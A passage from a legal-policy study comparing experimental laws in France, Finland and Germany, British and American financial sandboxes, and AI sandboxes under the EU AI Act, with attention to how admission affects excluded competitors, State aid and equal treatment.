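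Veesion could complain that two groups of companies analyse people's movements in similar ways but only one has a legal route to market. The complaint would probably fail, because the Conseil relied on the distinction between preventing attacks and preventing theft when it accepted the police trial, which did not cover risks to property alone.

### Finland: choosing participants at random

Finland tested a basic income in 2017 and 2018. Kela, the national social insurance institution, randomly selected 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving basic unemployment benefits from it in November 2016. They got €560 a month for two years, did not have to look for work to receive it, and kept it if they found a job. Participation was compulsory, because volunteers might have differed from other unemployed people in ways that distorted the results. The other recipients who met the selection criteria,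 well over 150,000 people, served as the comparison group.

The trial deliberately treated people in identical circumstances differently on a matter as important as their income. Section 6 of the Finnish constitution guarantees equality before the law and forbids treating people differently on personal grounds without an acceptable reason. Finland has no constitutional court. Instead, a committee of members of parliament, the Constitutional Law Committee, hears legal experts and gives an opinion on whether a bill fits the constitution, which parliament treats as authoritative.

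The committee let the bill go through as an ordinary law. It had held in earlier opinions that gathering information about a reform can justify unequal treatment. The trial must be based on an act of parliament and limited in time, and the differences in treatment must not be arbitrary or unreasonable. A random draw suits this approach because no official can favour anyone. The design also protected the participants, since €560 matched the basic benefit after tax and Kela topped up the payments of those who would otherwise have lost money.

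Finland's official guidance on drafting experimental laws now includes the same principle. Under *Requirement of proportionality*, published on the state's legal information site Finlex, differences between participants in an experiment and non-participants must not be unreasonable. This loose standard allows a large difference if the reason for it is good enough, and it does not require random selection.

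Even a well-designed trial becomes harder to interpret if the general rules change while it runs. In the first year of Finland's basic income trial, participants worked about as much as the comparison group. In the year to October 2018 they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. But at the start of 2018 the government had introduced stricter conditions for ordinary unemployment benefits, which affected the comparison group much more than the participants, so researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the basic income. An AI regulator that changed the general rules during a sandbox would have the same difficulty measuring the sandbox's effects.

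### Germany: experimentation clauses

In Germany the usual tool is an experimentation clause, a provision in an ordinary statute or regulation that lets an authority permit exceptions for testing. The federal economics ministry (BMWi) described how these clauses work in *Making space for innovation* (2019), a handbook for companies and officials. The ministry promotes sandboxes, so it is likely to read Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, permissively, but it still derives three limits from it.

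The first two conditions are legality and precision. A clause must let courts check what officials do under it, while leaving room for products that nobody predicted. The more important the matter, the more the legislature has to settle itself. If a statute lets the government make an ordinance, Article 80 of the German Basic Law requires the statute to specify the content, purpose and scope of that power.

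Article 3(1), the general equality clause, is the third limit. The ministry writes that experimentation can be an objective ground for unequal treatment, at least temporarily, if the treatment is proportionate. This view is more favourable to experiments than the one Philipsen and colleagues attributed to BaFin, the financial supervisor. Where an experiment affects fundamental rights, officials must also ask whether the right outweighs the value of the information it would produce.

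Article 3(1) also applies to the choice of participants. When more people want to join than the sandbox can take, places are scarce, and the ministry says the authority must allocate them transparently and without discrimination, similar to public procurement. Philipsen and colleagues reached much the same position from EU law on scarce permits. A rival that never had a chance to apply would therefore have a better argument against the selection than against the experiment itself.

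#### What the clauses look like

Legislators have handled precision in quite different ways.

| Clause | What it allows | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Carriage of Passengers Act, section 2(7) | Exemptions for new kinds of transport, case by case | Four years; no conflict with public transport interests |
| Energy Industry Act, section 119 | Departures from grid fee rules for members of one research programme | Expiry by 30 June 2022; no financial gain from the exemption |
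| North Rhine-Westphalia Media Act, section 30 | Tests of new media technologies | Six months plus three; a list of provisions the regulator cannot set aside |
| Trade Regulation Act, section 13 | Exemptions from rules on running a business | Five years; no departure from binding EU law |

The energy clause is the most useful model for dealing with competitors. Participants could recover losses that the ordinary rules would have caused them during the test, but they had to hand over any resulting profit to the grid operator, which used it to lower its charges. An AI regulator would find this difficult to copy because the main benefit of an exemption for an AI developer is often an earlier launch, and the profit from that is hard to calculate.

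The transport clause gave selected firms a larger advantage. Authorities used it to admit ride-pooling services from a Volkswagen subsidiary, Berlin's public transport company and a firm majority-owned by Deutsche Bahn. These were hardly newcomers with no other way to enter the market. In 2021, however, the federal parliament created a regular licence for pooled services, so in this case a special rule for a few firms led to a general one.

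Clauses can be so narrow that they go unused. The ministry's sample survey found no German state using the trade clause, and the only past use it found was an expired Berlin ordinance on Sunday auctions. Nobody had used an e-government clause in Saxony by 2017, partly because every exemption had to be limited in both subject and area. Saxony later required only one of these limits and extended the maximum period from three years to five.

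Authorities granted exceptions under a clause for drones so readily that the exception became the norm, and some states issued general permits. Operators complained that states decided similar applications differently. Article 3(1) does little about that, because it generally requires each authority to be consistent only within its own area of responsibility, so a company refused a permit in Bavaria generally cannot demand one on the ground that Hamburg gave one to its competitor.

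#### The attempt at a federal sandbox law

In November 2024 Germany's federal cabinet approved a draft Regulatory Sandboxes Act, the *Reallabore-Gesetz*. The draft would have set common standards for sandboxes, required authorities to give weight to innovation and regulatory learning when they used their discretion, and created a central advice portal. Exemptions would have stayed in the statutes for each sector, so the act would not have exempted any company from a particular duty. The governing coalition broke up the same month, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2025. The coalition that took office that May included sandboxes and experimentation clauses in its own programme.

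### Selection, time limits and evidence compared

| | France | Finland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Those the statute or regulation describes | Basic income trial: a random draw | Applicants, under transparent criteria when places are scarce |
| How long | A fixed term; no constitutional maximum for national experiments | Basic income trial: two years | A limit in the clause or the permit, from months to about five years |
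| How officials judge results | An evaluation that parliament must provide for | Basic income trial: comparison with people not drawn | Depends on the clause; some require a final report |

French law is the least demanding about who is chosen. The Conseil examined whether the purpose and conditions of the camera trial were precise, but not whether the selected places would produce reliable evidence. Germany examines the selection procedure more closely. Finland's trial had the strongest method, but a regulator could not simply apply it to frontier AI. A lottery among five developers would be fair to them, but one unusual company could determine the result, so the regulator would learn little.

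The German handbook warns against tests so long that they become permanent in practice and tests too short to produce valid results. The French cameras show that an end date is a weak limit when the same legislature can move it. *Tracing the Evolutionary Path of Experimental Law* (Flückiger 2024) lists conditions set by the Swiss government that address the risk of permanence more directly. Officials must be able to reverse the experiment, and they may not present a measure as experimental if they know from the outset that it is definitive. The second condition is good, but a challenger would usually struggle to prove what officials knew.

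The French rule of 1993 is still the strictest on evidence. It requires parliament to provide in advance for an evaluation that leads to a decision. Flückiger notes that some scholars go further and recognise a legal experiment only if it compares people under the new rule with a control group. The Finnish trial meets that condition, but the French camera trial and most of the German exemptions do not. Authorities grant the German exemptions to whoever applies with a suitable project, so these exemptions have the same sampling problem as other sandboxes. Regulators can still learn from them whether a product works or where a rule causes trouble.

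None of these national clauses can suspend EU law. If an AI company's duty comes from an EU regulation, a French or German experiment cannot remove it unless the regulation allows this, as the EU's AI Act does for sandboxes. A competitor may have to raise this objection in a different court from a constitutional objection. In France, it belongs before the ordinary and administrative courts, because the Conseil constitutionnel told deputies in 2023 that it does not review statutes against treaties when deputies refer a law to it.

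## Financial sandboxes and the advantage of being admitted

Whether a constitution permits an experiment that treats competitors unequally is a separate question from how much the experiment harms the firms left out. The best evidence on that harm comes from finance, where British and American regulators have selected individual companies for special treatment since the mid-2010s, and economists have tracked the companies selected in Britain.

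### How the British regulator chose its firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016 and admitted firms in two cohorts a year. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) counts 118 firms in the first five cohorts. Most were start-ups or small companies in fields such as payments, lending and insurance, but Lloyds and HSBC also took part.

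An applicant to the FCA's sandbox needed a genuine innovation that would benefit UK consumers, a developed test plan, safeguards for customers, and a reason for wanting the regulator's help. Knight and Mitchell (2019), in *The Sandbox Paradox*, add that the FCA favoured products that differed significantly from those on sale and disfavoured those with many comparable competitors. Admission therefore became harder as more companies offered similar products.

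Admitted firms tested their products for six months on a limited number of customers. The FCA could waive or modify its own rules, send a no-action letter, give individual guidance, or grant a restricted authorisation, which Knight and Mitchell liken to a learner's permit. Each firm also had a case officer, who helped it design the test, complete the authorisation paperwork and work out which rules applied. At the end, the firm filed a report and often applied for permanent authorisation.

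### Upstart's no-action letters

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) does not license lenders, so instead of restricted licences it offered promises not to enforce the law. It gave one to Upstart, whose machine-learning models use data beyond the usual credit history to help partner banks decide whom to lend to and at what price. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race or sex, and lenders could not be sure how it applied to such models.

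The CFPB issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart, in September 2017. Companies could apply if a product offered consumers a substantial benefit and the law was uncertain, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*. The letter ran for three years, and Upstart had to report lending and compliance data regularly.

A second letter followed in November 2020. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues Order Terminating Upstart No-Action Letter* (2022), the Bureau would make no supervisory findings and bring no action against Upstart for discrimination under the Act, and would not use its powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In return, Upstart had to notify the Bureau before making significant changes to its model.

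That condition led to the end of the arrangement. In April 2022 Upstart gave notice that it wanted to add a large number of new variables, and the CFPB said it needed time to evaluate them. Upstart then asked to give up the letter, and the CFPB terminated it that June. Upstart explained that it had to keep its models accurate during rapid economic change, according to a note by the law firm Orrick, *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022). Manas (2022), in *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request*, reports that Upstart also cited changing priorities at the CFPB.

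Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, but how much of that lending resulted from the letters is unknown. How the arrangement ended suggests that relief can become a burden for an AI company. A promise that covers one version of a model becomes less useful each time the company wants to update it, and Upstart eventually preferred to face the same enforcement risk as its competitors.

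#### The Bureau's policy in 2026

The Bureau later dropped its no-action-letter and sandbox policies, then revived them in January 2025 with a formal application process for the letters. According to Law360's *CFPB Bars Ex-Agency Attys From Revived Innovation Policies*, the Bureau refused to consider applications from companies represented by former agency lawyers, which would have reduced one kind of privileged access.

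The policies lasted four months, until the Bureau's acting head, Russell Vought, withdrew them in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. The notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but told staff not to rely on the documents during the review, according to RegReport's *Acting CFPB Head Vought Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents Issued Since 2011* (2025). The Bureau does not appear to have replaced the policies. If it sent a letter to one AI lender now, the lender's rivals would have no published criteria to hold the Bureau to.

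In April 2026 the Bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Act. Disparate impact is discrimination through a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group, a particular risk for algorithmic lenders. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and notes that courts may not agree with the Bureau's reading. If the rule survives, every lender will have part of the protection that only Upstart once had. Competitors could then no longer object to unequal treatment, although borrowers might have more grounds for complaint.

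### What admission is worth

Cornelli and colleagues studied 56 start-ups from the first five cohorts of the FCA's sandbox and recorded how much capital each raised per quarter between early 2014 and mid-2019. They compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later, which was possible because the cohorts started at different times. They also compared 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender.

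In both comparisons, firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Their probability of raising money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtain patents.

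The paper converts the 15% into about $700,000 by applying it to an average deal of $4.7 million. The dollar figure needs care because deal sizes varied so much that a few large ones probably pull the average up. Since firms raised nothing in most quarters, the paper uses the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, and a percentage calculated this way depends partly on the unit in which the money is measured. The paper reports similar results from other statistical methods.

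Selection is a bigger problem because the FCA looks for promising products, so admitted firms might have raised more money anyway. Matching firms by age and location does not account for the quality of their ideas. The comparison with later entrants is better because the FCA chose both groups. But a company may apply when it is ready to seek investors, in which case the timing of its fundraising would reflect its own plans as much as the effect of the sandbox. The study found no difference in fundraising trends before entry, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

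Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different result from Cornelli and colleagues. They matched sandbox start-ups one-to-one with other high-growth companies, using 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. Sandbox firms were stronger, averaging 22 employees against 11 and raising money in 17% of quarters against 13%. However, they did not do significantly better after entering than before. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mainly identifies good companies, and they attribute part of the disagreement to different statistical models. With only 38 pairs for fundraising, they could also have missed a real but moderate effect.

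The disagreement matters for a rival with a legal complaint. If admission itself brings in money, the rival has a grievance, at least during the two years when the effect is visible, whereas exclusion does it little harm if the FCA only picks firms that would have done well anyway.

Neither study directly measures what rivals lose. Cornelli and colleagues had to assume that capital raised by one firm does not reduce what others can raise, which they justified by noting that these deals were tiny compared with total UK venture investment. Hellmann and colleagues found gains for outsiders. More start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, and more raised money after four quarters. They suggest that outsiders can copy a regulatory solution once the FCA has accepted it. But their industry categories are broad. Of the 46 sandbox firms in the accounts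 sample, 20 belonged to "computer programming" or "other information technology" categories, so the start-ups that benefited may not have competed with the sandbox firm.

### What a decade of sandboxes has and has not shown

Allen (2025), an American law professor, accepts in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that sandboxes benefit the firms inside them, but objects that the studies measure little else. They do not show whether regulators wrote better rules as a result, or whether the new products helped anyone besides the companies selling them.

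She doubts that regulators learn as much as they hope. Firms volunteer for sandboxes, so a regulator learns nothing about companies that designed their products to comply with existing law, or about those that claim the law does not apply to them. Officials who have chosen a firm may want it to succeed and may become reluctant to share bad news about it with other regulators. She also cites Doug Sarro's research on Canadian crypto trading platforms, which found that regulators kept applying special sandbox terms long after the firms had nominally left.

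Sandboxes have a mixed practical record. A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance found that most regulatory questions raised by sandbox tests could be resolved without live testing. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. An international network of regulators tried cross-border testing in 2020 and received 38 applications, of which nine passed the assessment and two reached live tests. The network has not run another round.

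Allen argues against AI sandboxes partly because generative AI may not be useful enough to justify relaxing legal protections. Some of her examples, such as a model that miscounted the letters in a word, are out of date. Her argument about missing evidence does not depend on them, and it weakens the usual legal defence of sandboxes, that regulators learn enough to justify the unequal treatment.

### How admission disadvantages a rival

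Knight and Mitchell think sandboxes can be worthwhile but identify a paradox in their design. A sandbox has to give firms something valuable or none will apply, but whatever it gives may disadvantage firms outside. They call the advantage to admitted firms economic privilege and describe three main ways it arises.

The first advantage of admission is access to the regulator. A firm in the sandbox can ask its case officer how a rule applies and get an informal answer, while a rival outside has to hire a law firm, which can only offer an opinion about what the regulator thinks. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less from entry, which fits the idea that free guidance is valuable to firms without that expertise.

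Investors may treat admission to a sandbox as a sign that officials have checked the firm, or at least favor it. The evidence for this is fairly good. Funding rose soon after entry, the effect was larger for small and young firms, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. Investors know least about a company in these cases, so they would rely most on a regulator's choice.

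Finally, the admitted firm gains time. It acquires customers and builds a brand while its rival is still applying for a full licence. The studies of the FCA sandbox do not measure this advantage. It probably matters more in AI than in consumer finance, because an AI company can use what it learns from early customers to improve its next model.

The advantages can reinforce one another, since a firm with more capital can make better use of a head start. Knight and Mitchell also see a political risk: firms inside the sandbox have a reason to lobby for narrow entry, because a place is worth more when fewer firms have one. This prediction comes from economic theory, and they acknowledged in the 2020 version that there was little data to test whether the risks were materialising.

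### Is a place in a sandbox State aid?

An excluded competitor in the EU might try to use the ban on State aid. The ban applies only if five elements are present, and four of them are not hard to establish.

- *An advantage to an undertaking.* The firm avoids a compliance cost or gets expert help free.
- *Selectivity.* Officials choose the firms case by case. This is easier to attack than a rule that covers everyone who meets fixed criteria.
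- *A risk of distorted competition.* The admitted firm has rivals in the same market, and the claimant need not prove that it lost sales.
- *An effect on trade between member states.* Digital products cross borders easily, so even a small start-up can meet this condition.

Most claims would fail on the remaining element, a transfer of state resources. In *Sloman Neptun* (1993), the European Court of Justice considered a German shipping register that let shipowners employ foreign sailors on cheaper terms than German law would otherwise require. The state lost some tax and social security income as a result, but the Court held that this loss was inherent in the rules and not a way of funding the shipowners. A waiver that spares a firm the cost of complying with a rule looks much the same.

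*Eventech* (2015) is closer to a dispute between competitors. London let black cabs use bus lanes but excluded minicabs, which offered a similar service. The Court indicated that this did not appear to involve State aid. On state resources, it reasoned that authorities did not have to charge for the lanes. On selectivity, it reasoned that black cabs and minicabs were in different legal positions, partly because black cabs had to accept passengers at regulated fares. A sandbox firm and its rival may be much more alike, so the reasoning on selectivity would help defend a sandbox less than the reasoning on state resources.

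In 2011 the Court reached the opposite result over a Dutch scheme for nitrogen oxide emissions. The Netherlands had given large industrial plants free emission credits that they could sell. The Court treated this as State aid because the credits had a market price and the state could have sold them. Regulators do not normally sell places in sandboxes, and firms cannot trade them. If a regulator auctioned places and then gave one away, a rival would have a much better claim.

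A claimant would have a stronger case against the case officer's free help than against the waiver. Staff time costs money, and a free service from a public body can be State aid if a company would otherwise have to buy it. The help is probably worth too little to qualify, though, since EU rules generally exempt support of up to €300,000 per company over three years. An AI sandbox that supplied free computing power could quickly exceed that limit.

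So State aid law may cover the help that officials give a sandbox firm, but it largely does not cover the head start or the signal to investors. The result would be similar in the UK, where the Subsidy Control Act 2022 has replaced EU State aid control, because the Act also applies only to financial assistance from public resources.

### Replies to the objection

If State aid law does not correct the advantage that admitted firms gain, the sandbox's design has to. Defenders of sandboxes propose several remedies, which address different parts of that advantage.

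| Remedy | Access to the regulator | Signal to investors | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open admission under fixed criteria | Mostly removes it | Mostly removes it | Mostly removes it |
| Easier entry for a participant's rivals | Reduces it | Reduces it | Shortens it |
| Published guidance | Mostly removes it | Little effect | Shortens it |
| Written reasons for refusal | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

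#### Open admission

Australia's licensing exemption is open to every qualifying firm, so officials do not choose between competitors, and an investor learns little from a firm's participation. The regulator has to protect customers through fixed conditions, such as compulsory insurance and limits on the number of customers and the money involved. Knight and Mitchell warn that the criteria may still favour some firms by accident.

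This is the most complete answer to the equality objection, but only for products whose risks a regulator can limit in advance. It also gives up much of the close supervision that regulators hope to learn from. A dangerous AI model would be a poor candidate, because limiting the number of users does not necessarily limit the harm one of them can do.

#### Entry for rivals

A regulator that wants to keep choosing firms can make it easier for an admitted firm's competitors to get in too. Utah treats a competitor's presence in its sandbox as a factor in favour of admitting an applicant. The CFPB's 2019 policy let firms with a product substantially similar to an approved one rely on published information about that product when they applied. A competitor still has to notice the opportunity, prepare an application and wait for a decision, which could take 60 days at the CFPB and 90 in Utah. That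 delay is probably tolerable for a payment app, but for an AI developer it could last a whole product generation.

Such a rule fits badly with a requirement that products be novel, because a second firm that has to be more innovative than the first will struggle to qualify for the same relief. A regulator can reasonably prefer new products when places are scarce, because it learns more from them. But it has a weaker reason to refuse a close rival while the first firm is still exempt.

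The CFPB also allowed trade associations to apply on behalf of their members. This extends the benefit to more firms, but it still excludes those outside the association, and an association's application may be too general to obtain useful relief.

#### Published guidance

Publishing the advice that officials give sandbox firms is a good remedy for those firms' privileged access to it. Knight and Mitchell point to no-action letters from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which often contain legal analysis that other companies use to predict how the agency will treat them. They found the FCA's reports on its sandbox much less detailed. Publication cannot cover trade secrets, and some answers are too specific to help anyone else. Other firms can also learn from a published no-action letter, but it protects only its addressee.

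When the FCA publishes the names of admitted firms, competitors can find out about a special regime and challenge it, but publication can also strengthen the signal that admission sends to investors. The regulator could state that admission is not an endorsement, though investors may not take much notice.

#### Reasons for refusal

Utah requires its regulator to explain a rejection in writing. Knight (2022) recommended in *Maryland Should Consider Creating a Regulatory Sandbox* that administrators justify refusals, offer broad access and publish open guidance, so that a place in the sandbox would not become a "golden ticket". Written reasons do little to make up for the time a rejected firm has lost, but they give a court something to review. A firm that knows it was refused for lack of innovation can point to a similar product that was admitted.

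#### Treating outsiders fairly in enforcement

Officials may come to see sandbox firms as the good ones and be harder on everyone else. Knight and Mitchell argue that if two firms act in good faith and compensate customers for any harm, there is little reason to punish only the one outside the sandbox. They want enforcement staff to have explicit guidance that staying out is not evidence of bad faith. Without that guidance, a voluntary programme could become compulsory in practice, and officials could effectively veto who enters the market.

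Allen instead questions whether firms need relief at all. Many regulators already run innovation offices that answer companies' questions without suspending any rules, and she thinks much of the benefit of sandboxes comes from this kind of advice. An office that answers every firm and publishes what it can would leave all of them with the same legal duties. It would not help a company whose product the law prohibits, and the regulator would still have to decide whether to change the rule for everyone or make an exception for that company.

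## AI sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI sandboxes are closer to the advice offices that Allen prefers than to the British financial sandbox. The AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to provide a sandbox, but participants mostly get help following the rules rather than exemptions from them. They are also protected from fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, and this protection causes most of the legal difficulties.

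The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and applies most of its requirements to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the company responsible for it (the "provider") must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. In most cases the provider does this itself. Genicot and Moraes (2025), in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*, point out that a sandbox therefore has less to offer than in finance, where a regulator can let a start-up test without a licence. An AI provider usually needs no official permission.

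### Who runs the sandboxes

Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox at national level. A state may set one up jointly with others or join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage, and regions and cities may open more. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

The same law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An authority has three months to answer a sandbox application, so a hiring-software company that applies on the last day by which the sandbox must open might not hear back until November 2027, only a month before its duties begin.

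The Act lets two kinds of national authority run a sandbox. Genicot and Moraes think market surveillance authorities, which police AI systems already on sale, are better suited to the job because the work is largely advising on compliance. If a system in the sandbox processes personal data, the data protection authority must also take part. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) may run a separate sandbox for the EU's own institutions.

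### The plan and the exit report

A participant and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the project's objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. Genicot and Moraes compared this plan to a contract and asked whether a participant would need a second plan to test on real users. The 2026 amendments settled the question by making the real-world testing plan part of the sandbox plan.

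During the project, the authority gives guidance and helps identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it keeps its ordinary powers. Genicot and Moraes give the example of a recruitment tool that turns out to disadvantage candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. If the developer cannot fix the problem, the authority may suspend or end the test.

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The participant can also ask for written proof of what it completed successfully. Market surveillance authorities, and the private bodies that certify some systems, must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent.

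This advantage is modest. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that a participant does not leave with a presumption of conformity, so authorities do not have to assume that its system complies. A company that follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, does get that presumption. Ahern suggests that companies may therefore find the sandbox unattractive. But the standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. For now, a sandbox may therefore be one of the few places where a company can find out what officials expect.

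Competitors can learn only part of what a participant learns. The authority may publish an exit report only if the participant explicitly agrees. It must publish its annual reports or abstracts of them, but Genicot and Moraes doubt that abstracts allow proper public scrutiny. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the learning outcomes are available to all AI innovators. Competitors will benefit from these outcomes only if authorities publish their answers to legal questions in enough detail for others to use.

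### Admission and the priority for small firms

Article 58 leaves the details to secondary rules that the Commission adopts in an implementing act. The act must open sandboxes to any provider that meets transparent and fair criteria, guarantee "broad and equal access", and ensure that capacity keeps up with demand. These requirements are close to the selection procedure that Philipsen and colleagues recommend, and they give a rejected firm specific rules to cite in court.

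In December 2025, the European Commission published its draft rules for AI sandboxes, the *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025). The draft would let any provider within the scope of the AI Act apply to join a sandbox if it meets the conditions. The Commission had not yet adopted the regulation when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) appeared in April. The July amendments then added governance and cooperation between authorities to the matters the regulation must cover.

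Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) take part in the sandboxes free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, the draft would let authorities recover costs from larger companies. Charging a large company would weaken any claim that it receives State aid, since it would be paying for the help.

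SMEs established in the EU also have priority access to the sandboxes. If a large applicant objected that this is unequal treatment, the legislature would have a good answer, because Article 58 refers to SMEs' limited legal and administrative capacity, which is directly relevant to a programme that mainly gives legal guidance. Priority is also milder than the exclusion of major technology companies that Ruschemeier proposes. It could have the same effect in a sandbox with only a few places, but an authority that never had room for large applicants would struggle to show that it kept up with demand.

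#### Could a frontier developer enter?

The admission rules do not exclude large companies. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) adds that participation is voluntary and that Article 57 does not limit it to high-risk systems. But a frontier developer would have trouble finding a sandbox for most of its own products because of how the EU divides supervision.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has exclusive responsibility for an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. It also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, including AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and AI for critical infrastructure.

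Since July 2026, Article 57(3a) has allowed the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. National sandboxes cover systems that national authorities supervise, and the amending law's preamble calls for a clear boundary between the two. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model can therefore apply to a national sandbox. A frontier developer that builds a hiring tool on its own model probably has to wait for the AI Office to open a sandbox, which it is not required to do.

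SMEs and small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown the SME category) also have priority in the EU-level sandbox. This priority is an odd fit for the systems that qualify, because many of them will come from large companies and most start-ups build on models they did not train. A small developer that trains its own general-purpose model could still benefit.

The frontier developer could argue that the two firms are comparable in light of the Act's purpose because its hiring tool carries the same risks as the start-up's. The EU could reply that it gave one supervisor responsibility for both the model and the system. That is a reasonable ground for different procedures, but a weaker one for giving the developer no sandbox at all. Even so, the developer loses little, since it can still ask the AI Office for advice and test outside a sandbox. Entering a sandbox also would not suspend the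 separate duties on its underlying model, which for the most capable models include the systemic-risk rules.

### What the regime relaxes

The AI Act gives authorities no general power to waive its requirements for sandbox participants. Most of those requirements apply only once a system is on the market or in use, and a sandbox project comes before that. So a company developing its system in a laboratory is in much the same position inside a sandbox as outside it. Many consumer and product safety rules also apply only from the point of sale, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as a company processes personal data, including for an experiment.

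Article 59 relaxes the GDPR's restriction on reusing personal data for a new purpose. It lets sandbox participants use data lawfully collected for other purposes to develop, train and test certain AI systems. The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public services. The participant must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, and keep the data in a separate, protected environment. A cancer-screening system might qualify, but most commercial chatbots would not.

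A company outside the sandbox cannot use Article 59, which puts it at a disadvantage if it is building the same cancer-screening system. Close supervision of sensitive data is a plausible reason for the difference. Genicot and Moraes also report doubts about whether Article 59 is lawful, since Alexandra Papageorgiou has argued that it lacks some of the safeguards the GDPR requires of laws restricting data protection rights.

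### Real-world testing outside a sandbox

Companies can get more practical relief under Article 60, without joining a sandbox. It lets providers of high-risk systems test them on real people before the conformity assessment. Because the test does not count as putting the system on the market, most high-risk duties do not yet apply. *From Blueprint to Reality* (Genicot, 2024) describes this as closely akin to a regulatory exemption. The GDPR and the Act's bans on certain practices still apply.

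| | Sandbox | Real-world testing outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The authority and the participant agree a plan | The market surveillance authority approves a testing plan |
| Guidance | The authority must provide it | No duty to provide it; the authority may inspect without notice |
| Time limit | Depends on the project | Six months, with one possible extension of six months |
| Public information | Annual reports; exit report if both sides agree | Entry in an EU database, with some exceptions |
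| Fines | Protection for following the plan in good faith | No explicit protection |

Test subjects must normally give informed consent, and the provider must report serious incidents. Genicot and Moraes expect this route to appeal to companies whose systems are nearly ready, because it is probably faster. They worry that regulators will learn less from it, because it requires no exit report.

The exemption is open to every provider that meets the conditions, so it raises few problems of equal treatment. The 2026 amendments extended it beyond listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, to products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states permit similar tests for AI in vehicles, aircraft, machinery and other products, under national frameworks that they must notify the Commission of. Access to these tests will therefore depend on which states allow them.

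Companies that test on real people inside a sandbox must also follow the Article 60 rules, but Article 76(2) lets the authority depart from two of them. The first is the time limit, so a participant may be able to test for longer than a competitor outside the sandbox. Closer supervision can explain that difference. The second is the safeguard for test subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Genicot and Moraes found no explanation for this departure in the Act. Under *Arcelor*, the EU legislature is expected to justify differences in treatment with objective reasons, so a court would probably find the second departure harder to accept.

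### Can the AI Act block fines under other laws?

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not protect sandbox participants from fines, but negotiators later added that protection. Under Article 57(12), participants remain liable for damage they cause to others. But if they follow the plan, the terms of participation and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine them for breaking the AI Act. The same holds for another EU or national law if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the project and gave guidance on how to comply.

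Genicot and Moraes question whether the first part of the protection has any effect in a laboratory, where most of the Act's duties do not yet apply. It could matter in real-world testing, for instance if the authority approved a consent procedure that later proved inadequate. The wording is also inconsistent. In the text reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VI*, the sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the sentence on fines mentions only "prospective providers". Taken literally, this could exclude a company from the protection against fines if it already sells an AI system and joins a sandbox to test a major change to it. This may be a drafting error, but such a company would want the point clarified in its sandbox plan.

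The second part could be worth a great deal, since GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Genicot doubts that the AI Act has the authority to limit regulators' powers under other laws, though this doubt is stronger for some laws than for others.

If the other law is national, the participant has a fairly good case. EU regulations take precedence over conflicting national law, so a national court would have to set the fine aside. An authority could still argue that the EU went beyond its powers. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to improve the single market, and Article 57(12) covers every national law that an involved authority enforces, without naming any. It therefore falls short of Ranchordas's standard for experiments, under which the statute should state which provisions officials may disapply.

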